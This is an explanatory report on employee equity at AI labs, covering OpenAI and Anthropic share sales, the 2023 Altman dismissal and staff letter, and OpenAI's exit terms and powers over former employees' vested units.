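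A 30% discount would reduce the $6.4 million that the engineer could not sell in 2024 to about $4.4 million. This is an estimate of the equity's value to the engineer, and some outside buyers would have valued it much more highly. Business Standard's *Anthropic backers offer up to $500 million in IPO shares* reports that, before Anthropic's listing, a broker was offering investors up to $500 million of shares from other backers' allocations at 3% to 5% above the listing price. A buyer eager to invest in a popular company may pay extra for stock that an employee would sell for less. A cautious employee therefore has a strong reason to sell when the company allows a sale at the full price.

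### Why unvested equity keeps people in their jobs

Jochem and colleagues used a change in American accounting rules to test whether the prospect of forfeiting unvested equity stops people from leaving. A standard adopted in December 2004 required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had granted years earlier. To avoid the charge, 723 companies let their executives' options vest immediately. On average, this brought vesting forward by 19 months for chief executives, who could then leave with an extra $0.8 million of options.

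Companies that chose early vesting might have differed from others in other ways, so the researchers compared companies with different deadlines. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. The companies had set their financial years long before the rule existed. Departures rose first at companies that brought vesting forward in 2005, and a year later at those that did so in 2006.

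An increase of one standard deviation in the fraction of options that vested early raised the share of chief executives who chose to leave each year from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The companies that lost executives then raised the pay of those who remained by 11%, compared with similar companies that lost none. They also took 106 days longer to find a permanent successor than companies that lost a chief executive without having changed their vesting.

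The engineer in the example had $4.1 million of unvested equity in late 2024, five times the amount that made such a difference to these chief executives. On that evidence, the engineer would be very unlikely to resign. But by October 2025 only about $2 million would have been unvested, despite the much higher share price, and by the end of the year all of the equity would have vested. OpenAI would need to make new grants to give the engineer the same incentive to stay.

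The comparison needs care because the study covers executives at listed companies, who could sell the shares from their options on the stock exchange as soon as the options vested. Vested equity at a private lab can stay locked up for years. A tender offer also pays for equity that has already vested, so it does not change what an employee forfeits by leaving. It may still make leaving easier, since someone with $8 million in the bank can more easily give up $4 million in unvested equity, but the study did not test that.

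*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2019) found that early vesting also led chief executives to cut investment and report higher short-term earnings, and that they later sold more of their equity. A lab's leaders could be similarly tempted before a tender offer or listing, for example to put off spending that would lower the share price. An ordinary engineer also benefits from a high price on the day of the sale but has much less power to raise it.

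### Whether to sell or hold

Anthropic's staff sold less than buyers wanted in 2026, although all this research suggests that employees should be keen to sell when they can get the full price. The company opened the offer in late February, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). Holders sold $4.66 billion of shares, which was 7% below the bottom of the planned range of $5 billion to $6 billion and 22% below the top.

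The sellers still took out a great deal of money. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so few current staff beyond that number could have met the one-year service requirement. If there were 1,200 sellers, including former employees, they would have averaged $3.9 million each, nearly twice the $2 million maximum in the 2025 buyback, so Anthropic had probably raised the cap. Some of the shortfall may have come from people who reached the new cap and would have sold more, and the rest came from people who chose to keep shares they could have sold.

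Optimism is the most obvious explanation. The share price had nearly doubled since September 2025, and anyone who expected the growth to continue had reason to wait. The listing price in November was more than three times what sellers received in April, but staff did not know in the spring that this would happen, so the later rise is not evidence of what they were thinking.

The 2025 buyback may have made it easier for optimistic employees to keep their remaining shares. In the earlier example, an employee with $2 million in savings wanted almost twice as much for the same shares as an employee with $200,000. Similarly, someone who had already sold enough shares to buy a house could take more risk with the rest. This would explain how staff could be both cautious about money and reluctant to sell, although many of those eligible in 2026 had joined too late for the 2025 buyback.

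Some employees may have been waiting for a listing. Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement on 1 June, about two months after the sale, and Anthropic (2026) said only that this gave it "the option to go public". If employees guessed in the spring that a listing was coming, missing one tender offer would have seemed less risky. But they would still have gained nothing by waiting unless they expected the price to rise.

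A smaller group had a tax reason to wait. Employees who had exercised options less than a year earlier could qualify for the lower capital gains rate on any gain since exercise by holding their shares longer. At the top federal rates, they would keep more after tax even if that gain shrank by a fifth while they waited. Employees who had held shares for years had no such reason, and those with unexercised options would first have needed the money to exercise them.

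Charitable plans may also have kept some shares off the market, since donors can often save tax by giving shares directly instead of selling them first. Mint reports that Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. Even so, each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing. No figure is available for how much stock other employees held back from the April sale to donate.

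Optimism probably explains more of the shortfall than the tax and charitable reasons do, because it could affect every holder, while those applied only to some. An employee who kept $1 million of stock in April out of optimism was betting it on Anthropic's growth, when their unvested equity and salary already depended on that growth.

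## The share sale pending when OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, employees were partway through the largest share sale the company had arranged. Investors had valued OpenAI at about $28 billion that April. By October, a group led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was offering to buy staff equity at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Nover's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* lists Sequoia Capital and Khosla Ventures among the other investors.

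The buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more, from employees and other holders, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million. A billion dollars was a little over 1% of OpenAI at the offer price. Split equally among its roughly 770 employees, that would have been $1.3 million each, although former staff and other investors could sell too.

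The engineer in the earlier example had vested equity worth about $5.0 million at the offer price, or about $1.6 million at April's valuation. Holders had until early December to accept the offer, and Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that the buyers had not yet wired the money.

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The fullest dated account of that week is from GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. OpenAI*. In the lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury sided with Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case, so the documents are a partial record.

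Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Thursday night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday and immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and several senior researchers followed him.

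On Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they now expected either no sale or one at a lower price (*OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). By that night the sale "appeared safe", because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

By Saturday evening, lawyers for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever later said in a deposition that the board held brief talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

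Altman's return looked much less likely on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

The staff letter circulated on Monday 20 November. Its signers said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Fortune first counted over 500 signatures from about 700 employees. Later the same day, Fortune (2023) reported more than 700 out of 770, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives more than 730. The next day, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725. The highest figure in later accounts is 738. By any of the later counts, more than 90% of the company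 had signed, including Murati and Sutskever.

It is less clear who wrote the letter. Fortune's writer understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it, but did not say which firm or how they knew. By another account, long-serving employees with a lot of equity drafted it, and both accounts may be true. Either group would have gained if the sale went through, but the 700 others who signed the letter may have had different reasons.

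Altman and the directors negotiated through Tuesday, and Nadella and other Microsoft executives vetted candidates for a new board. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo would form the new board.

### How the sale survived

People close to the sale were generally more cautious about its prospects that week than commentators were. A person with knowledge of Thrive's plans told the South China Morning Post (*Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*) that the firm was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could get Altman back, but that the plans could be in danger if he stayed away. Fortune's writer called the deal "as good as dead" without him. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, said the staff's profit participation units were already worthless and that the board had destroyed a chance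 of generational wealth.

That last judgement proved wrong within days. After Altman's reinstatement, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and should close in December, though it could not establish whether Sound Ventures would still take part. OpenAI then gave employees another month to decide, until 5 January 2024, according to HRKatha's *No change in OpenAI’s tender offer plan for employees* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the deal was complete by mid-February.

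Sellers got the price they had been offered in October, about two months later than they had expected. The three former employees were wrong about the outcome, but they spoke when Altman was out and the company's president had just resigned. It is not known what Thrive would have paid for the company without Altman.

That week, Thrive was both the buyer and one of the investors trying to get Altman reinstated. Employees could see without a warning from Thrive that the sale was more likely to go ahead if he came back, so the pending offer gave the firm influence whether or not it meant to use it.

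### What Microsoft offered

The signers could threaten to leave because Microsoft had promised them jobs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed the promise, as Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* reports. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, also tried to recruit OpenAI researchers, offering to match the cash and equity of any who resigned.

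Nadella has since confirmed that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from Nadella's trial testimony, up to $29 billion. The lower figure is about $32 million per employee, more than three times the $10 million value of the engineer's whole grant at the offer price.

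A few people held far more than that engineer. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that by May 2026, when OpenAI was worth about $850 billion, Brockman's stake was worth around $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. If they owned the same fractions of the company in 2023, their stakes together were worth about $3.7 billion at the offer price. Subtracting that from the $25 billion still leaves an average of almost $28 million for everyone else. On paper, the $25 billion looks large enough to have covered the staff's equity at an $86 billion valuation.

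But accounts differ on what Microsoft would have matched. GeekWire describes compensation and unvested equity. The American Bazaar lists salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations". According to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026), the new subsidiary would have acquired the equity stakes of employees who moved. Those stakes would presumably have included vested units.

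The difference would have been worth millions to long-serving staff. The table shows what the engineer would have had in each case, assuming a mass departure made OpenAI's units worthless.

| Outcome | Vested half | Unvested half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the $86 billion price holds | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
| The engineer moves and Microsoft replaces everything | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
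| The engineer moves and Microsoft replaces only unvested equity | Nothing | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| The engineer stays and OpenAI falls to its April valuation | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| OpenAI collapses and Microsoft replaces nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Even if Microsoft had fully replaced their equity, employees who wanted cash would have been worse off than with the pending sale. SemiAnalysis guessed that Microsoft would pay in its own stock, vesting over several years, with packages above $10 million for long-time OpenAI employees. Microsoft stock is easy to sell once it vests, but the engineer would have had to work at Microsoft to earn the already vested $5.0 million again.

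Staff also had to decide without knowing most of this. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate became public only through the lawsuit. In November 2023 Microsoft's promise to match their pay was verbal, and some of them doubted it, according to Best of AI, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. Microsoft had recently laid people off, frozen salaries and cut bonuses, and its own employees were angry at the idea of paying newcomers so much more. An OpenAI engineer could reasonably have wondered whether Microsoft would keep its promise.

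Several current and former employees later said the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, according to Wccftech, another outlet relaying Business Insider. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that staff thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic and feared losing money by moving there.

The directors could not know how many signers were bluffing. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella told the court that he too had feared employees would leave en masse, and that if they did, he wanted them at Microsoft rather than at a competitor. The offer could therefore change the board's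 decision even if few of the signers wanted to accept it.

### Money, and the staff who could not sell

Hundreds of the employees who signed probably had nothing they could sell in the pending sale. This is evidence against the idea that employees signed to protect it, since most signers would then have stood to sell.

The signature counts do not include start dates, but OpenAI's next sale, in late 2024, allows a rough estimate of how many signers had joined during 2023. About 400 people qualified for that sale under its two-year rule, so they had received equity by about the end of 2022. If all 400 still worked at OpenAI in November 2023 and signed, then about 325 of the at least 725 signers had joined during 2023. Under a one-year cliff, these recruits would have vested nothing by then, so they could not have sold in the Thrive offer, whatever its other rules.

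The estimate leaves out early employees who had no equity left to sell by late 2024. To close the gap, more than 300 of them would have to have been on staff in November 2023, which seems unlikely because so few people had been given the chance to sell large amounts.

Recruits still had money at stake. Best of AI reports that equity packages were typically worth $2 million over four years, on top of salaries that usually started at $300,000. A grant of that size made in the spring of 2023 would have been worth about $6.1 million on paper by October, before allowing for dilution. Although none of it had vested, the recruit could lose all of it if OpenAI fell apart.

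Microsoft's offer should have mattered most to these recruits. A promise to replace unvested equity would have covered all they held, so they had no financial need for Altman to return. Long-serving staff risked losing vested units and an imminent payment. If money was the main motive, they should have wanted Altman back more than the recruits did. This is consistent with the account that long-serving staff wrote the letter, but it doesn't explain why nearly everyone signed, unless the recruits doubted Microsoft's promise.

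### Loyalty to Altman

Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. By his account, they were already doing so on Friday, before Nadella had offered anyone a job and before the press had reported that the sale was in trouble.

Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, found further evidence of loyalty in several employees who said they had signed the letter even though quitting could cost them their visas. This evidence is weaker than it would be if signing had meant quitting, because the letter committed them only to the possibility of leaving. The collapse of OpenAI would also have put their visas at risk, so a visa holder could sensibly have signed in the hope of never having to move.

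Business Insider's sources said most staff did not want to follow Altman to Microsoft, though loyalty to him should also have made them willing to go. Perhaps they were loyal to him as the head of OpenAI but much less interested in working for him at Microsoft.

Loyalty to Altman may account for many of the signatures, but those of Murati and Sutskever, two of the most senior people on the list, are harder to explain this way because both had serious complaints about him. Murati said at the trial that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the outside directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and had thought they should dismiss him.

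### What the board left unexplained

When employees signed on Monday, the board had given them almost no reason for the dismissal. It had published one vague phrase about candour and, as Fortune (2023) noted, nothing further. People guessed at the reason, and one venture capitalist suggested to Fortune that somebody might have arranged the firing to get OpenAI's unusual corporate structure overturned.

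Toner testified that the directors acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reports. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives or employees that he should go. Nadella could not get an explanation either. He called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News, and suspected that jealousy had played a part.

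The letter criticized the board's competence and how it had carried out the dismissal. People angry at being told nothing could be expected to make these complaints, but so could people worried about their equity, who were unlikely to mention that worry in an open letter.

A fuller explanation would probably have led fewer employees to sign, because some might have recognised the behaviour the directors described. Sutskever said in his deposition that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, which may be why the directors did so little to prepare them. But a lack of information does not explain why he and Murati both signed, since they knew more about the case against Altman than almost anyone.

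### Pressure from colleagues

Many employees felt pressured to sign, according to Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider report. In an interview reported in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner similarly said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. Her account is not neutral, because she had voted to dismiss him and lost her board seat over it, but the employees who spoke to Business Insider had no such dispute with him.

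The pressure to sign could build as the count rose. When 500 of 770 people had signed, someone who hesitated had about 270 colleagues in the same position. At 738 signatures, only about 32 people were left, and if Altman returned, he or anyone else could identify them by comparing the letter with the staff list. Each new signature made it more awkward to hold out. For a cautious person, signing was also the safer choice. If Altman stayed away, signing carried little risk, since the board could hardly punish nearly the whole company.

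That explains the last few hundred signatures much better than the first ones. The first people to sign on Monday morning had no long list to be missing from, and they signed while the board was still in charge. The speed of the signing proves little by itself, since 200 people who already agreed with the letter could also have signed within a few hours of seeing it.

### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

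An employee who thought the board was right about Altman could still have signed the letter calling for his reinstatement if they believed the company would not survive without him. By Monday they had good reason to believe this. The president and several senior researchers had resigned, the company was on its third chief executive in four days, and Microsoft and Salesforce were openly recruiting its staff.

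Sutskever told the court that he changed his mind because he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. In his deposition, he described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. As he remembered it, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Executives who heard that could no longer count on the board to give way to save the company.

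Fear of collapse explains more of the signatures than any other motive. It explains why recruits with nothing to sell, people who did not want to work at Microsoft, and senior figures who distrusted Altman would sign. The fear could also grow as the letter circulated, because each signature made a mass departure look more likely, even to people who had no intention of leaving.

This fear is difficult to separate from money, because OpenAI's collapse would have destroyed its employees' equity along with their work. Musk's lawyers tried to separate the two when they asked Sutskever whether he had been concerned, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing his equity. He said he had not. If he then owned the same fraction of OpenAI as in 2026, his stake was worth roughly $700 million at Thrive's price. When the lawyers asked what he had thought it was worth, his own lawyer told him not to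 answer.

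## What happens to the shares of people who leave

An employee who leaves a private lab normally loses unvested equity and keeps the rest. Ilya Sutskever, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024 and still owned a large stake two years later. But former employees still need the company's permission to sell, and the company no longer has retention as a reason to grant it. Until mid-2024, OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former employees from a sale, cancel their vested units or buy those units without their consent.

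### The powers in OpenAI's documents

Staff held their profit participation units through two linked companies, both called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Altman signed, set the rules for one of them. Under these rules, people who left kept a claim on future profits but had no right to vote or see the accounts. Once a year they could pay an accounting firm to check whether they had received the payments due to them, and the firm could tell them only whether they had.

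OpenAI's harshest power over people who left was to cancel their units. Leavers lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days, promising not to pursue legal claims against OpenAI. OpenAI could also cancel the units of someone it removed for cause, or because it had decided in good faith that keeping them as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A former employee could therefore lose all their units without breaking any specific rule. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2024 that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

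The agreement also let OpenAI buy a former employee's units at any time, with or without the person's consent, for the units' "fair market value". Some former staff feared they would be paid nothing, because each time they received units they had sent the US tax authority a form that put the grant's fair market value at $0. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0, which left open whether it had ever required one at a higher price.

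A forced sale at a fair price could still have been very costly. The engineer in the earlier example had vested units worth about $1.2 million in the spring of 2023. If OpenAI had bought them then, the engineer would have missed their rise to about $24 million by August 2026.

OpenAI could also exclude holders from sales, a less conspicuous power because they would still own their units. The manager of Aestas, itself an OpenAI company, decided who could sell, how much, when and at what price. Exit papers seen by CNBC stated that departing employees could not take part in future sales unless they signed. Even those who signed had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

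A spokesperson said OpenAI had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. This assurance was limited because OpenAI decided who was eligible. There is no public case of OpenAI barring a former employee from selling altogether, but it did limit people who had joined competitors to private sales outside its tender offers. OpenAI said the law required it to share certain information with everyone in a tender offer, and it did not want competitors to see that information.

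Former OpenAI staff typically sold their shares months after current staff. In at least two tender offers, former staff could sell only up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI said it separated the groups to avoid delaying the sale for current employees, and to find out how much those employees wanted to sell before it committed to terms for everyone else.

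The lower cap also kept former staff dependent on OpenAI for longer. A current employee with $10 million of vested units could sell them all at once, while a former employee with the same units would have needed five sales, or about five years at one sale a year, even if the price never rose.

The last of these powers was to fill former employees' orders only after those of current staff. The manager's freedom to set the terms of a sale already allowed this, and OpenAI made it an explicit rule in June 2024.

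### The exit papers and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The exit papers from OpenAI (2024) required employees who resigned to sign a release of legal claims and promise never to make disparaging statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. They could discuss the terms only with their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and were liable if any of those people disclosed them. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

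The agreement made exceptions for rights that people cannot legally sign away, and leavers could still give information to government agencies. But in return for signing, they got only equity they had already earned. A commenter in a forum thread started by simeon_c pointed out that companies usually offer extra severance pay for such a promise.

The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days to sign, but some people got only a week, according to Gizmodo's summary of documents leaked to Vox. Mowshowitz (2024) adds in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI extended the deadline when people held out, but that its lawyer had discouraged a former employee from consulting an attorney.

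Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and had resigned by 18 April 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company.

The equity at stake was worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo wrote in the forum thread that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, so on TIME's figure the family would have had roughly $350,000 left without it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He said he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it, and one reader asked whether he could have done more good by taking the money and giving it away.

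According to Mowshowitz, everyone who left before Kokotajlo had signed the agreement. This is hard to check, since the agreement stopped people who signed it from saying so. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* reports that Cullen O'Keefe, who also left OpenAI around this time, has said he is under no non-disparagement obligation to the company, though he may have been under one before.

### OpenAI's reversal in May 2024

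The exit terms became widely known on 17 May, when Vox published the first of two articles about them (Piper 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*). Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologised for the cancellation provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

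Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to a passage quoted by Hasnain, Vox then obtained a letter, signed by Kwon, that told leavers to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units. Altman's signature was on the Aestas agreement, which contained the cancellation clause.

Mowshowitz finds it highly implausible that the executives did not know about the terms, although the agreement runs to more than fifty pages and a chief executive might sign it without reading every clause. He also notes that OpenAI claimed to have spotted the problem in February, yet its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed exit papers with the same kind of terms on 29 April. Even if the executives did not know in earlier years, the company was slow to stop using the terms once it had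 noticed them.

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the contract. Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity after all.

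OpenAI also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from their existing promises, CNBC reported. The release excluded mutual promises, where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes it as covering "a majority" of past employees.

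Outsiders could not easily tell who was still bound by a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) invited former employees to say publicly if they were free to speak, and kept a spreadsheet of the answers. Someone who wasn't on the list might still be bound, or might not want to get involved.

Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, doubted that the message was legally binding, because OpenAI had not signed new agreements with the people concerned. He was more worried that it did not mention tender offers. He cited Vox's reporting that when employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from future sales instead. That threat was probably easier to defend in court, since private companies have wide discretion over who may sell. It could also be nearly as damaging to someone who needed cash, because OpenAI was unlikely to pay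 dividends for a long time.

### The policy change in June 2024

Former employees saw the same gap. In late May one of them emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and in what circumstances. He had received no reply by 11 June, when CNBC described the company's sale rules. Another employee, who had just resigned, told Altman in an internal Slack channel that their trust in the leadership was "completely broken".

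Two lawyers who spoke to CNBC anonymously criticised how OpenAI treated people who had joined competitors. One thought there was a plausible case that the company penalised them for changing jobs, and the other called it "undue pressure". Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private shares, thought the treatment was bad for morale because current employees know they will leave one day too.

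OpenAI changed the rules within two weeks. It shared the new policy with holders through its equity software, and CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reports it. The table compares the new policy with OpenAI's earlier practice.

| Power over former staff | Known use before June 2024 | OpenAI's position from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | None, according to OpenAI | Promised in May not to do so |
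| Forced repurchase | None at $0, according to OpenAI | Will not enforce the clause and will revise the documents |
| Exclusion from tender offers | People working for competitors | People working for competitors take part like other former staff |
| Later sale dates | Typical | Current and former staff take part equally in annual offers |
| Lower cap | $2 million instead of $10 million in at least two offers | Same cap for current and former staff |
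| Last place in a cutback | No reported case | Current staff sell first |

Former staff benefited a good deal from this, but the new policy was an internal document that OpenAI could later replace. OpenAI has since continued to include former employees in its share sales.

### What priority for current staff can cost

In OpenAI's next sale, to SoftBank in late 2024, former employees had the same $10 million cap as current staff. They had the lowest priority if sales had to be cut back, but OpenAI assured them that they could sell at least $2 million each, Goldman reports. She notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, appeared to qualify. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees took part.

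An example shows how much the ranking and the minimum can matter. Suppose buyers commit $1.5 billion, current staff offer $1.4 billion of shares, and 100 former staff offer $6 million each, for a total of $0.6 billion.

| Rule | Current staff sell | Former staff sell | Each former employee sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the same cut | $1.05 billion (75%) | $450 million (75%) | $4.5 million |
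| Current staff first, no minimum | $1.4 billion (100%) | $100 million (17%) | $1 million |
| Current staff first, after a $2 million minimum for former staff | $1.3 billion (93%) | $200 million (33%) | $2 million |

Without a minimum, current staff sell $1.4 billion of shares to the buyers, which leaves $100 million for former staff. Paying each former employee the $2 million minimum takes $200 million, so current staff have to sell $100 million less unless the buyers add more money.

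In this example, OpenAI could not both meet this minimum and keep its promise to fill current employees' orders in full, because together they would cost $1.6 billion, which is more than SoftBank's limit. The real sale probably avoided this problem, since the reported total was about $100 million below the limit.

A minimum helps people with small holdings most, since someone offering $2 million or less sells everything. A former employee who offered $6 million and sold $2 million would have kept $4 million of shares. On the assumptions used for the engineer's grant, those shares would have been worth about $11.4 million by October 2025. Former staff who missed out on a sale could therefore end up richer than if they had sold, but only if they could afford to wait and OpenAI let them sell in the next offer.

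### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's later vesting changes

Former employees could take part in Anthropic's 2026 sale if they met its one-year service rule, according to Outlook Business. Press reports mention no lower cap for former staff and no priority for current staff. Priority would have made no difference, because sellers' orders were not cut back.

Former employees could meet OpenAI's holding rule after they left, but they can't add to their length of service to meet Anthropic's rule. Someone who left OpenAI after 14 months would have had to wait until their grant was two years old to sell. Someone who left Anthropic after 14 months could sell in 2026 if they had vested shares. But under a two-year service rule like the one Anthropic used in 2025, someone who left after 18 months would never qualify.

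There is much less public evidence about Anthropic's exit agreements than about OpenAI's. A lawyer who writes such agreements told Mowshowitz they would be surprised if Anthropic did not also ask for a non-disparagement promise in return for equity. This was a guess based on common practice, and the lawyer did not claim to have seen Anthropic's agreements.

OpenAI has since reduced what employees lose by leaving early. It cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it in December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shortened its own cliff in the summer of 2025.

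The table shows how much of a $2 million grant someone who leaves would keep under each rule, if the grant vests evenly over four years and the share price does not change.

| Leaves after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nothing | Nothing | $125,000 |
| 9 months | Nothing | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| 15 months | $625,000 | $625,000 | $625,000 |

The stated aim of ending OpenAI's vesting restriction for new hires was to let them take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The change also lets a researcher who becomes uneasy after three months resign without losing all the equity they have earned.

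Under the old cliff, someone who left OpenAI after nine months had no equity, so the company had no financial hold over them. Since the change, they would leave with $375,000 of equity in this example. If the two-year rule applies, they cannot sell it for at least another fifteen months, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company until then.

### How an unused power can discourage criticism

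A former employee deciding whether to criticise OpenAI in public has to consider what the company might do, even if it has never punished anyone. Suppose someone has $6 million of vested units and thinks there is a 5% chance that speaking out will get them barred from future sales. If being barred would halve the units' value to them, the expected cost of speaking out is 5% of $3 million, or $150,000. Most people gain no money from criticising a former employer, so even a small risk can keep them quiet.

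Vague rules make this worse. A former employee who must comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI" cannot know exactly what is forbidden, and will probably avoid anything that might be.

Even people who had the exit papers disagreed about what they banned. Departing employees had to promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* read this as a broad ban on harming the business, while Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only banned stealing business relationships. Someone with millions at stake would be wise to assume the broader meaning.

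This influence does the company no harm unless it excludes a critic, which would bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Former staff can escape the influence only by selling all their shares, and Mowshowitz wrote that in their position he would do so at the first opportunity. The old $2 million cap prevented anyone with a large holding from doing that.

The best evidence that the threat worked is how many people signed. If Mowshowitz is right that nobody refused before Kokotajlo, everyone who left OpenAI with vested units over about five years accepted a lifelong ban on disparaging it. But OpenAI prevented less criticism than the number of signatures suggests, because people with no complaints gave up little by signing. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post also doubted that many people would pay millions for the right to be ruder about the company on Twitter.

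The former employee who emailed OpenAI in May 2024 wrote that he and others still needed more answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation" through their vested equity, even though OpenAI had already promised not to cancel anyone's units. This is one person's account, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a private email to the company.

Silence is harder to interpret. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's team for long-term AI risks, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. He may have been protecting his equity, honoring a duty of confidentiality to the company, or keeping his reasons private.

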